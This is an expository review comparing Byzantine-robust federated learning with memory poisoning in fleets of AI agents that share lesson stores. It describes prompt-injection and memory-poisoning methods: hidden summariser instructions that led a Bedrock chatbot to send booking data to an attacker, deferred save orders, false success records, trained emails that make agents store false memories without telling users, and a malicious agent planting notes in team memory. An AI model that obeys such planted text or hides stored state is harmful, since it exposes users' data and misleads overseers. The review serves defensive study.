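# Honest agents that relay poisoned inputs, compared with malicious clients in federated learning

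## What do Byzantine guarantees in federated learning assume?

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its many owners. Each owner, or client, uses its data to compute a change to the model, called an update, and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates. Because the server never sees the data, a client can deliberately send a false update that may pass for an honest one. Computer scientists have designed combining rules that withstand a minority of such clients, and have proved how much damage that minority can still do.

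Fleets of AI agents have begun to pool what they learn as well, often as written notes. Suppose one agent has to connect to a payment service and reads, on a web page that an attacker has edited, that the connection only works with certificate checks turned off. It then records this as a rule for the other agents. The rule is false and dangerous, but the agent followed its instructions and its operator meant no harm.

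Byzantine guarantees in federated learning are designed for malicious clients. How far they apply to honest agents that relay poisoned inputs depends on their assumptions, at least one of which is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of the goal rather than listed with the others.

### A round of federated learning

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server selects some clients, for example phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. It sends them the current model. Each client runs a training program on its local data and computes how the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should change. The server collects these changes and combines them, in the simplest case by averaging. It then applies the combined change to the shared model.

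For training on mobile devices, Avent and colleagues give figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population of a million to ten billion, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. Google was already training parts of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple its "Hey Siri" classifier. In a smaller variant, perhaps two to a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together, and the same members can take part in every round.

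A defender can use the fact that each update is a vector, a list with one number per parameter. The server can average the updates and measure the distance between any two of them, so it can at least check whether one lies far from the rest. Plain averaging does not use these distances, so a single client can move the average anywhere by sending large enough numbers.

### A fleet and its lesson store

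Here, a fleet is a set of running agents, often copies of one model, that share what they learn. The agents write lessons, which can be facts, rules, past examples or skills, into a common memory called the lesson store, and read them when they start a new task.

One such store is already in commercial use. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a memory that several of GitHub's programming agents share. In GitHub's example, the code-review agent notices that a change updates the same version number in three files. It uses a storage tool to write a short record with a subject, a fact ("API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation"), the three file locations as citations, and a reason for keeping the record. When a later session starts, the system adds the most recent records for that code repository to the working agent's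 prompt. Before relying on a record, the agent is instructed to check whether the cited locations support the fact, and to store a corrected version if they don't.

In live tests, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), the feature has been on by default for individual subscribers to those plans since March, so a fair number of people now use a lesson store without having chosen to.

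GitHub also tested the store against sabotage. Its engineers planted false records that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and they report that the agents found the contradiction in every test case. The published test did not include a misled agent, which would cite the passage that misled it. That passage would exist and would support the agent's false record.

Other designs stay closer to the federated round. In *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), each client improves a shared document of written skills. After a filter removes private details, the client sends the server a few edits to named rules (append, insert or replace) and a summary of what it learned. A language model on the server merges the edits into a candidate document, which the clients score on their own test tasks. The server publishes the candidate if its combined score is at least as high as the current version's.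 This method beat the strongest competing one by up to 22%.

Agents can also adopt one another's lessons without a merging step. In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), the rules and skills that one agent has summarised from its tasks pass directly to others. The gain from pooling has limits even when nobody attacks. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), which pools experience across different users' agents, found that a larger memory does not necessarily improve performance.

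### Where the Byzantine model comes from

The word "Byzantine" entered computing through a story about generals. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor if it sends inconsistent information to the other two, although engineers had generally assumed they could. In 1982 the same three researchers retold the problem as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. Lamport later explained that he had learned the value of a good story from the popularity of Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem.

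In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the men, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything they wish. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

With only oral messages, a commander and two lieutenants cannot guarantee agreement if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He must obey the commander if the commander is loyal, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" must retreat.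 A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. In general, agreement through oral messages requires more than two thirds of the generals to be loyal. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit.

The definition of a Byzantine fault does not depend on motive. When "The Byzantine Generals Problem" discusses real computers, it uses "loyal" to mean nonfaulty, so a burnt-out circuit counts as a traitor just as much as a processor controlled by a saboteur.

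The later part of the paper, on reliable systems, also applies to misled agents. The usual way to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. This works only if the processors start from the same input, and any single input comes from one physical component, such as a radar in a missile defence system. Here the radar is the commander. The first condition requires all working processors to use the same reading, and the second requires them to use the radar's reading if the radar works. If the radar is faulty, the second condition does not apply. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may deliver meaningless values, and that a solution can guarantee only that every processor uses the same one. When the radar reports an aircraft that does not exist, a correct protocol makes all the honest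 processors agree on that false report.

So agreement among honest parties and correct input were separate problems from the start. Lamport and colleagues recommended using several radars for any important input, but added that this is not enough on its own, because the processors must still use the redundant readings in the same way. An agent's equivalent of a radar is the web page, document, message or tool output that it reads while working.

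### What robust aggregation guarantees

Federated learning adapts the Byzantine generals problem to a setting where participants report to a central server. A Byzantine participant may send the server anything, coordinate with others, and know the full system. The server is trusted and combines what the participants send. This makes the problem easier because no client can tell different recipients different things, and the limit on misbehaving participants rises from one third to one half. Here *n* is the number of participants and *f* is the largest number of them that may misbehave.

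The server now needs a combining rule whose result stays close to the average of the honest updates. Researchers call such a rule robust aggregation. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the measure of closeness that much of the recent theory uses, (*f*, κ)-robustness. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, state it as follows. A rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust, with *f* < *n*/2 and κ ≥ 0, if for any updates $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ participants

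$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\kappa\,\lVert\Sigma_S\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}},$$

$$\bar g_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}g_i,\qquad \Sigma_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-\bar g_S)(g_i-\bar g_S)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The left side is the squared distance between the result and the group's average. The right side contains the spectral norm (the largest eigenvalue) of the group's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the updates in the direction in which they differ most. The inequality has to hold for every group of *n* − *f* participants because the server does not know which group is honest. The squared error is therefore at most κ times this variance among the honest participants, whatever the others send. If the honest participants all send the same update, the result is exactly that update.

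The earlier version by Allouah and colleagues has the total variance over all directions on the right side. This total is never smaller than the variance in a single direction, so the newer form is stricter for the same κ. The two forms are the same when each participant sends one number.

Take ten participants who each send one number. Eight are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, whose average is 1.0. Two attackers send 100. The plain mean of all ten is 20.8, which is useless. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, and averages what remains. With *f* = 2 it drops both attackers and also two honest values, 0.8 and 0.9, and returns 1.05. (For real updates the server does this separately for every parameter.)

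The attackers would gain nothing by being subtler. Had they sent 1.2 instead of 100, the result would again be 1.05, and if they send very low numbers it is 0.95. No pair of lies takes it outside that range. The general guarantee is looser. Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is robust with

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

which comes to 8/3 here. The variance of the honest values is 0.015, the product is 0.04, and the theorem therefore promises a result within 0.2 of the honest average. The actual error is 0.05.

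The errors from individual rounds do not average out over a training run. Allouah and colleagues bound how far the final model is from a point where the honest participants' average loss is flat, to which training on honest data alone could have converged. Part of their bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but a term of 4κ*G*² remains however long training continues, where *G*² is an upper limit on how much the honest participants' updates differ. No learning algorithm can avoid this kind of error entirely, because the worst-case error is always at least on the order of (*f*/*n*)*G*².

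This arithmetic does not apply to sentences, because "turn certificate checks off" and "leave them on" have no average. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that conventional federated learning does not suffice for agents, because their abilities also lie in their memory, tools and skills. Lan and colleagues therefore use a language model to merge edits where an ordinary server would add up numbers. To keep the theory usable, the examples from here on treat a lesson as a vote for or against a claim, so closeness to the honest average becomes agreement with the honest majority. If eight honest agents split six to two in favour of a true claim and two attackers vote against it, the claim still wins by six to four. If the honest agents split five to three, the attackers force a tie. Lamport and colleagues similarly noted that a few traitorous generals can sway a vote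 only when the loyal ones are almost evenly divided.

### The premises

Byzantine guarantees assume that **fewer than half of the participants misbehave**. Suppose five of ten participants send 1, the other five send 100, and either group could be Byzantine. The rule must return 1 if the first group is honest and 100 if the second is, but the inputs are the same in both cases, so no rule can do both. The guarantee also weakens well before half of the participants misbehave. Allouah and colleagues show that κ is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for any rule, which for ten participants is one third with two attackers and 2 with four. For the trimmed mean, κ rises from 8/3 to 36 over the same range. A server that uses the trimmed mean must also choose in advance how many values to drop, so it needs an upper limit on the number of bad participants.

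**Honest participants hold sound data.** This assumption is unstated, but it follows from the theorems' goal of approximating the honest participants' average. Allouah and colleagues call a machine honest if it follows the prescribed algorithm correctly, and they seek a model that suits the honest machines' data, whatever those data are. If the eight honest participants in the example had all measured with a gauge that reads three units too high, their average would be 4.0, the trimmed mean would return 4.05, and the guarantee would still hold. This is the same problem as the phantom aircraft. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) does account for corrupted data, by treating a worker that correctly runs the algorithm on a poisoned dataset as faulty. But such a worker then counts toward *f*, and somebody has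 to be confident that *f* is large enough.

**Honest updates differ only within a bound.** Clients have different users and different data, so their honest updates disagree (this is called heterogeneity), and a false update can pass for an honest outlier. If the eight honest values are instead four zeros and four twos, their average is still 1.0, but with two attackers at 100 the trimmed mean returns 1.33, an error more than six times as large as before. Theorists therefore assume a bound on the disagreement (the *G*² above), and Farhadkhani and colleagues note that without one there is no meaningful guarantee against Byzantine participants or poisoned data. It is hard to say how large the bound is for a fleet of agents. Agents that do similar work on one codebase may agree on most lessons. But *XferAgent* (2026) shares experience among agents of different kinds and across diverse tasks,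 where one would expect more honest disagreement, making a false lesson harder to detect.

**The same participants stay malicious over time.** Many practical defences assume this, although the definition of robust aggregation does not, since it concerns a single round. Attackers can keep their false updates within the ordinary noise of honest ones and push slightly in the same direction every round. No single round is enough to detect them, and earlier work has shown that a method without memory may therefore never converge. The leading defences use information from earlier rounds. Some have each worker send a running average of its recent updates, which cancels honest noise but preserves a steady push. Others keep statistics on every worker and filter out those that drift away from the rest.

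All of this assumes that a worker's past behaviour helps predict its present behaviour. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, observe that the vast majority of research keeps the same workers bad for the entire training run. If a bad worker turns honest, its running average still reflects its earlier misbehaviour for the length of the method's memory, which for the usual momentum method is on the order of √*T* rounds in a run of *T* rounds. Earlier work had shown that convergence is impossible when the bad workers change in every round. Dorfman and colleagues address part of the range between these two cases with a method that needs a memory of only about log *T* rounds on average. It keeps nearly the best known convergence rate as long as the bad workers change in no more than about √*T* rounds, or about 100 in a run of 10,000, ignoring constants. With more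 frequent changes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number.

This premise is doubtful even in ordinary federated learning. On mobile devices, Avent and colleagues expect a client to take part in a given training task only once, and the server cannot address clients individually, so it has little history to consult. A fleet can give its agents lasting names and log everything they write, but the agent that recorded the false rule about certificates was reliable before it opened the page and may well be reliable again on its next task.

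## How does an honest agent come to write a harmful lesson?

Suppose the agent that has to connect to the payment service opens the attacker's page. A tool fetches the text and adds it as a few more paragraphs to the agent's context, which is all the input the language model uses to produce its next step. The context already contains the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the output of earlier tools and any lessons loaded from the store.

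Those paragraphs become a lesson only if something triggers a write to the store and the agent includes the false claim in what it writes. An attacker who controls only the page can often cause both.

### Losing track of the source

Developers label the parts of a context so that the model can tell a user's message from a tool's output, but the labels are not always reliable. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which source a model internally attributes a passage to. They found that this attribution depends on how the text sounds. If a web page contains a command in the style of a user, the model represents it much as it would a real user's command, despite the label. The researchers also planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning in prompts and tool outputs. This attack worked in 60% of attempts on leading models,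 against a baseline near zero, and the role confusion measured by the probes predicted its success before the model produced any output.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in models. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a model can follow a sentence on a web page as if it were an order. They also lose track of where claims came from. When a web page, a user's message and a company manual are in the same context, the model may give the page's claim as much weight as the manual's.

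The page can state the false rule about certificates in the flat tone of technical documentation, without giving any instructions. If the agent has lost track of where the claim came from by the time it writes its notes, it records the claim as one more fact about the payment service.

### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

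The simplest way is by following an explicit instruction to remember something. Designers intend such instructions to come from users, but one on a web page can have the same effect. A more deceptive instruction tells the agent to save a claim when the user next agrees to something. The agent asks an ordinary question, the user says yes, and the agent saves the claim with what appears to be the user's approval.

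Many agents also have a standing policy to save whatever seems useful. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had similarly vague criteria in its system prompt, and GitHub's coding agents store facts in much the same way. Such a policy covers a tip on connecting to a payment service, so nobody needs to tell the agent to save it.

A third channel is the summary that the model writes and keeps when its context fills up or a session ends. According to Dash and colleagues, the prompts for this step typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can make the same claim several times in different words. The attacker can also choose the length of the page so that the context fills up while the claim is still in it.

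Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates an attack on this step. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot on Amazon's Bedrock platform with the default prompts. A user gave the chatbot a link to a page about national parks with text hidden from human visitors. The chatbot answered the user's question normally because the hidden text targeted the summary at the end of the session. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the summariser treated the attacker's orders as part of its instructions and copied them into the summary under an invented heading.

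Bedrock loads such summaries into the instructions for later sessions, and developers can keep them for up to 365 days. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the chatbot made the booking and quietly sent the details to the attacker's server. Unit 42 reported a single demonstration with no success rate, and had left Bedrock's optional guardrails off. Amazon replied that switching them on prevents the attack.

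### Why a skill that works gets trusted

The remaining channel turns a finished task into a skill, a set of steps that the agent can load and follow next time. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes skills on its own initiative, for instance after it recovers from an error or completes an unfamiliar job. Dash and colleagues report that nothing inspects a skill before HERMES saves it. If the agent turned off certificate checks during the task because a page recommended it, the skill will include that step alongside the sensible ones.

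HERMES also revises its skills as it uses them, based on new observations from each run. The agent treats steps that finished without an error as validated and builds its revisions around them. If a harmful step finishes without an error, later steps may come to rely on its output.

The certificate example shows why this is a poor test. An error-free run shows only that a step did not break the task, and a dangerous step can pass every time. Skipping certificate checks may pass more reliably than the safe alternative, since a program that never checks certificates never reports a bad one. If someone later removed the step and the connection failed, the failure would look like proof that the step was necessary.

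Dash and colleagues inferred this reinforcement from HERMES's design and did not measure it by running a poisoned skill many times. The closest measurement comes from *MemoryDojo*, in which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious instruction in a tool result and then let the agent work through further tasks, updating its memory after each. In 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison, depending on the memory system, at least one poisoned entry was one that the system had written or rewritten after the attack. The researchers had kept retrieved memories out of the material for new entries, so some of the poison must have spread through what the agent did and said afterwards, or through the memory system's own rewriting, rather than through simple recopying.

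An attacker can also supply a false record of success without running a task. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) prepared 100 ordinary records of data-analysis work and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. They worded the unsafe records like common requests and tagged them as validated and safe. For 12 test queries, the agent's memory returned 48 records that the agent would have read before starting work. Poisoned records made up 23 of these (48%), though they were only 9% of the store.

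The experiment is less convincing about how such records get into the store. The agent, running on the older model GPT-4o, executed code contained in a document, and that code built the poisoned store. The agent never judged the shortcuts to be worth saving. Srivastava and He also counted only what the memory returned, not how often the agent would have followed the bad advice.

### Deceived, hijacked and malicious

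The Bedrock chatbot and the agent with the certificate rule both picked up something harmful from a web page, but only the chatbot was hijacked. It obeyed an outsider's hidden instructions, and for as long as such instructions steer an agent, it behaves like a participant under the attacker's control. The agent with the certificate rule was deceived. It kept following its rules and working on its task, but it wrote down something false because its source was false.

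Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition that helps to separate the two. In their terms, an agent suffers an indirect prompt injection at step *t* if it follows an instruction *x* such that

$$\exists\, s\in\mathcal{L}(x):\; s\notin S_{\mathrm{auth},t}\quad\text{and}\quad H_a(a_t,\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},o_0)=0.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the set of sources the instruction came from, and $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$ is the set of sources the system has authenticated, such as a logged-in user. $H_a$ equals 1 if the action $a_t$, given the history $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, serves the user's objective $o_0$, and 0 if it does not. So the instruction must come from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's objective. Siu and colleagues use a cooking assistant as an example. A recipe site is an unauthenticated source,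 but following its instruction to set the oven to a given temperature helps to make dinner. If an email contains an instruction to send out all the customer data, following it does not help an agent whose job is to summarise emails.

The Bedrock chatbot meets both conditions when it sends off the booking details. The deceived agent probably meets neither when it saves its rule, because the page gave it a statement rather than an order, and recording how to connect to the payment service looks like a useful part of the job. A false rule never serves the user's objective, but a check could use that fact only by first detecting that the rule is false, and then it would not need the definition.

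Siu and colleagues treat memory poisoning separately and place the security failure in a later session. In their example, a document plants the claim that a certain user has temporary administrator rights, and the agent later grants that user access to a database. The framework is less consistent about intermediate cases. It counts a recipe site choosing which of the user's cards to charge as a violation, even though paying serves the task, but its final formula would allow this. The same inconsistency applies to a deceived agent's write.

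A malicious contributor differs from both kinds of agent because its operator or controller intends the harm. It can keep lying from one task to the next, invent its sources and coordinate with accomplices. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) makes a similar distinction and lists different warning signs for each case. A malicious agent may write unusually often or contradict established facts. Detection depends on records of where the content came from when an agent has stored bad outside data in good faith.

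Hijacking and deception can also follow one another. An order hidden in a page usually stops working when the session ends and the context is cleared. But if the order has reached the store, it can hijack each later session that loads it, as happened to the chatbot days after the user opened the page.

### How often agents store the poison

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often these attacks succeed. Each of its 3,240 test cases has two sessions. In the first, the agent performs an ordinary task involving an email, a file, a web page or other outside material that contains the attacker's text. A language model then checks whether the harmful content has reached the agent's memory. In the second session, the agent receives a new request on a related subject, and the language model checks whether the stored entry affects the agent's response. The researchers tested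 OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

The write rate, which is the share of exposures that end in a stored harmful lesson, averaged 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. On average, 17.40% of the stored entries influenced the later session on OpenClaw, and 64.70% did on HERMES. These averages give every type of attack equal weight.

| Attacker's text | Write channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored entries with later effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored entries with later effect |
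|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to save a claim | Explicit instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Order that waits for the user to agree | Explicit instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated in several forms | Summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
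| Task with a harmful step | Skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Plausible false facts are the closest match to the certificate page. Such a fact reached memory and then affected a later session in about 0.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES (the product of the two rates). Both ran the same model, so the difference comes from the agents' design. HERMES has a much more permissive policy on what to save, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks something up only when the agent decides to search. These design choices make HERMES easier to poison, but they are also supposed to make it better at long jobs, so a developer cannot simply switch them off.

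An attacker who can only mislead an agent is less effective than one who can give it orders, but not by much. On both systems, a false record of a past success got into memory more often than a direct order to save something, but the ordered entries had more effect once stored. On HERMES, 37% of direct orders and 26% of false records influenced a later session.

These rates come from one model and may not hold for others. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the benchmark also gave the agent the attacker's text as a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched the text with a tool. The warning might have lowered the rates, but it is hard to know by how much. Dash and colleagues also excluded memory stores that several users share, so MPBench measures how a lesson enters one agent's memory but not how it would affect a fleet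 of agents.

### Why detectors miss plain statements

Developers already use detectors that scan incoming text for hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, caught 84.44% of the attacks with explicit markers, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.50% of those without. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

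Training on examples of memory poisoning helped little. Detection of attacks without markers by PIGuard, a much smaller detector, rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, the best result of any detector. But PIGuard became slightly worse at catching explicit attacks, and its false alarms rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor did no better on unmarked attacks after the researchers adapted it.

A larger detector would face the same difficulty. A false statement of network policy looks just like a true one, so the detector would have to know the actual policy to tell them apart. Unlike a federated server, a detector that reads a single page has nothing to compare it with. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checks when the agent writes to memory, starting with narrower rules about what it may save.

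### Newer models

Newer models seem to have become better at ignoring crude orders. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with emails that told them to save a false memory silently. Five handwritten versions of this attack failed in all 56 test cases on both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then trained a language model to write the emails. It practised on a local imitation of a personal agent and earned rewards when the agent stored the false memory and did not mention it in its visible reply. In the test, the model could send only one email per case and received no feedback. An attack succeeded if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no hint of it and acted on it in a later session. When the agents processed their inboxes in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Sonnet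 4.6. One input detector missed 92% of the malicious emails.

Zhang and colleagues believe that the trained emails work because they present the claim as authoritative, reusable knowledge rather than as information from a single email. If so, the attack relies largely on deception. But the researchers infer this from the emails' success on other agents with quite different designs. The emails may well contain instructions too, so the experiment does not cleanly separate deceived agents from hijacked ones.

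Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker's text may reach an agent's memory without fooling the agent. With the recent model GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's aim during the poisoned task in only 21% to 25% of runs. Yet four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the attacker's text in about 98% of runs or more, and the fifth did so in 61%. These systems automatically process a record of every session, including tool outputs, so they can store the text even if the agent ignored it. The text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs.

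Filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations beforehand weakened the attack, mainly because the poison then competed with more entries for retrieval. One system no longer acted on the poison in any later task, but another still did in 45% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a vigilant user who questions the agent. The agents had not mentioned the new memory unprompted, but they mostly answered truthfully when asked. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the false memory was still stored in 67.9% of cases, but the agent's replies revealed the attack in about 93%, and the rate of complete success fell to 1.8%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate of complete success fell to 23.2%.

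## What happens when other agents read the lesson?

Once the certificate rule is in the lesson store, it can reach agents that never visit the attacker's page. It does harm only if the store keeps it where other agents can read it, an agent retrieves it for a later task, and that agent acts on it.

How far a lesson can spread depends on who can read it. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a memory shared by several users and agents. A language model writes down a lesson from each graded run, based on the evidence, and decides who may read it. The model can restrict an entry to one user, to one agent, or to one user on one agent. Anything else goes into a section that everyone reads, including "a fact about a single task". The certificate rule concerns a payment service and no particular user, so it would go there. The model must also give a run's recorded verdict more weight than the agent's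 own account of it. This helps against an agent that falsely claims success, but the run that produced the certificate rule did connect.

Stores commonly find lessons by similarity. A program turns the new task and each stored entry into vectors and returns the entries closest to the task. An agent connecting another customer to the same payment service would probably receive the rule, because its task resembles the one that produced the rule.

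### What the reader can tell about the writer

The reading agent sees the lesson as text in its context, often with little sign of where it came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how much information about a claim's origin is kept when a model writes the claim to memory. They built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or preference directly. In the other, the same claim comes from a source that has no authority to state it for the user, such as a third party's report, and the user never confirms it. Seven language models, each with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, turned these histories into memories.

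The models left out about three quarters of the unconfirmed claims and usually dropped the limits on use from those they kept. Of all the unconfirmed claims, 17.8% became memories that implied more authority than the source had, while 8.2% kept the distinction. Agents given a memory without its source took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average. When the instructions forced the models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unconfirmed claims gained authority, but also telling the models to preserve the speaker and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%.

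A reader of the pool may therefore be unable to tell whether another agent worked out a lesson itself or copied it from a web page. The surrounding system may have more information. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory manager that records which agent wrote an entry, whether the content came from a tool or another outside source, and which older entries it derives from. The reading model sees at most a few of these fields. Even the full record identifies only the writer, not its motive.

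### How a stored claim gains credibility

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests whether a false claim becomes more persuasive as part of a team's shared experience. Three agents running on the small model GPT-5.4-nano answer multiple-choice questions. Each answers alone in the first round. In the second, each sees the other two answers and may revise its own, and a strict majority decides the team's answer. If that answer is right, the basic version of the team's shared memory stores the whole discussion. Before each new question, all three agents receive the three most similar discussions from memory.

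In the attack that Ahn and Chang call MIMPA, one agent on the team is malicious. It knows a question that the team will face later and the wrong answer it wants the team to give, but it doesn't know the right answer. Ten other questions come first, and the attacker can use three of them to plant its claim. It picks the three most similar to the later question, answers them correctly, and adds a note to each response. The note describes the later question, presents the false claim as a correction to outdated guidance, and limits the correction to questions that fit the description. Because the note doesn't apply to the current question, the team still answers that question correctly, and its memory stores the discussion, including the note, as a success.

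They ran it on 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (problems that require reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The table gives the share of questions that the team answered correctly without an attack but with the attacker's answer during one. G-Memory is a more selective memory system.

| Memory | Benchmark | Attacker states the claim, no poisoned record | Poisoned record, no attacker present | Poisoned record and attacker |
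|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Basic | TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Basic | MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory | MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory | TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory | MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

With the basic memory, stating the claim during the debate changed 15 of 83 correct answers on TruthfulQA, while the record alone changed 50, even though more honest agents had to be misled. An attacker in the debate already has one of the three votes and needs to win over only one honest agent. When an honest agent takes the attacker's place, two of the three agents have to be misled by the record.

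Other features of the experiment favoured the record over the attacker's direct claim. The agents had the record from the start but saw the direct claim only in the second round, after they had each given an answer. The direct claim also lacked the note's description and limits. And the prompt described each record as coming from a team that had "reached a verified successful outcome". This was true of the old question, but nobody had verified the note.

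A further test removes some of these differences. Ahn and Chang cut the stored note down to the correction alone and had the attacker argue for it in the debate. This changed 20.5% of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, 56.6% on TruthfulQA and 55.2% on MedMCQA. The attacker's claim was therefore about three to six times as effective when a stored record supported it. Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little, but these are large.

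In a repeat of the experiment, Gemma 4 31B was harder to persuade directly. The attacker's claim changed at most 7.6% of correct answers with the basic memory, but the record alone changed between 48.8% and 64.6%. Discussion did not help much. With only the record, the average probability that the honest agents gave the wrong answer fell from 0.61 in the first round to 0.59 in the second. They had all read the same record, so they had little reason to correct one another.

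### Why some answers resist

MMLU-Pro was the hardest benchmark to attack with GPT-5.4-nano. Once a poisoned record had reached the agents in the full attack on the basic memory, the team gave the attacker's answer 38.0% of the time, compared with over 80% on the other two benchmarks. Ahn and Chang say this is because agents can work out these answers themselves and notice that the record contradicts them. A plausible misconception or a specialised medical fact is harder to check this way.

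Other work suggests the same. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports, from a study of 20 models, that models correct injected facts that conflict with what they learned in training. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) covers the opposite case, questions that a reader can answer only from memory. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models.

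An agent that can work out the answer is protected only if it trusts its own result. In one of Ahn and Chang's examples, an honest agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78, then chose $4,738.42 because the record's description matched the question. With Gemma, the full attack changed 87.8% of correct answers even on MMLU-Pro.

An agent cannot work out from general knowledge what one company's server requires, so the certificate rule can pass as a local exception, even though the agent may well know that switching off certificate checks is dangerous. MIMPA's notes benefited from the same effect. Adding the limits on where the correction applied raised the success rate more than adding the description did, on every benchmark and with both memory systems.

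G-Memory weakened the attack but did not stop it. It gives the agents one successful past discussion and three general insights drawn from earlier tasks. When the memory had stored a poisoned record, one reached the agents in 51% to 58% of cases, compared with 87% to 100% for the basic memory. On TruthfulQA, the record alone was less effective than the direct claim, so storing a claim does not always make it more effective. This reversal did not recur with Gemma.

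### From a malicious writer to a deceived one

If a deceived agent and a malicious one store exactly the same words, a reader who sees nothing else about them has no basis for treating the two lessons differently. So the danger from a credible record also applies to deceived agents. The theory cannot predict how often the two would write the same words. No published experiment appears to compare a deceived and a malicious writer with the same lesson. Zhan and colleagues come closest, but they vary the source of a claim rather than the writer's intent.

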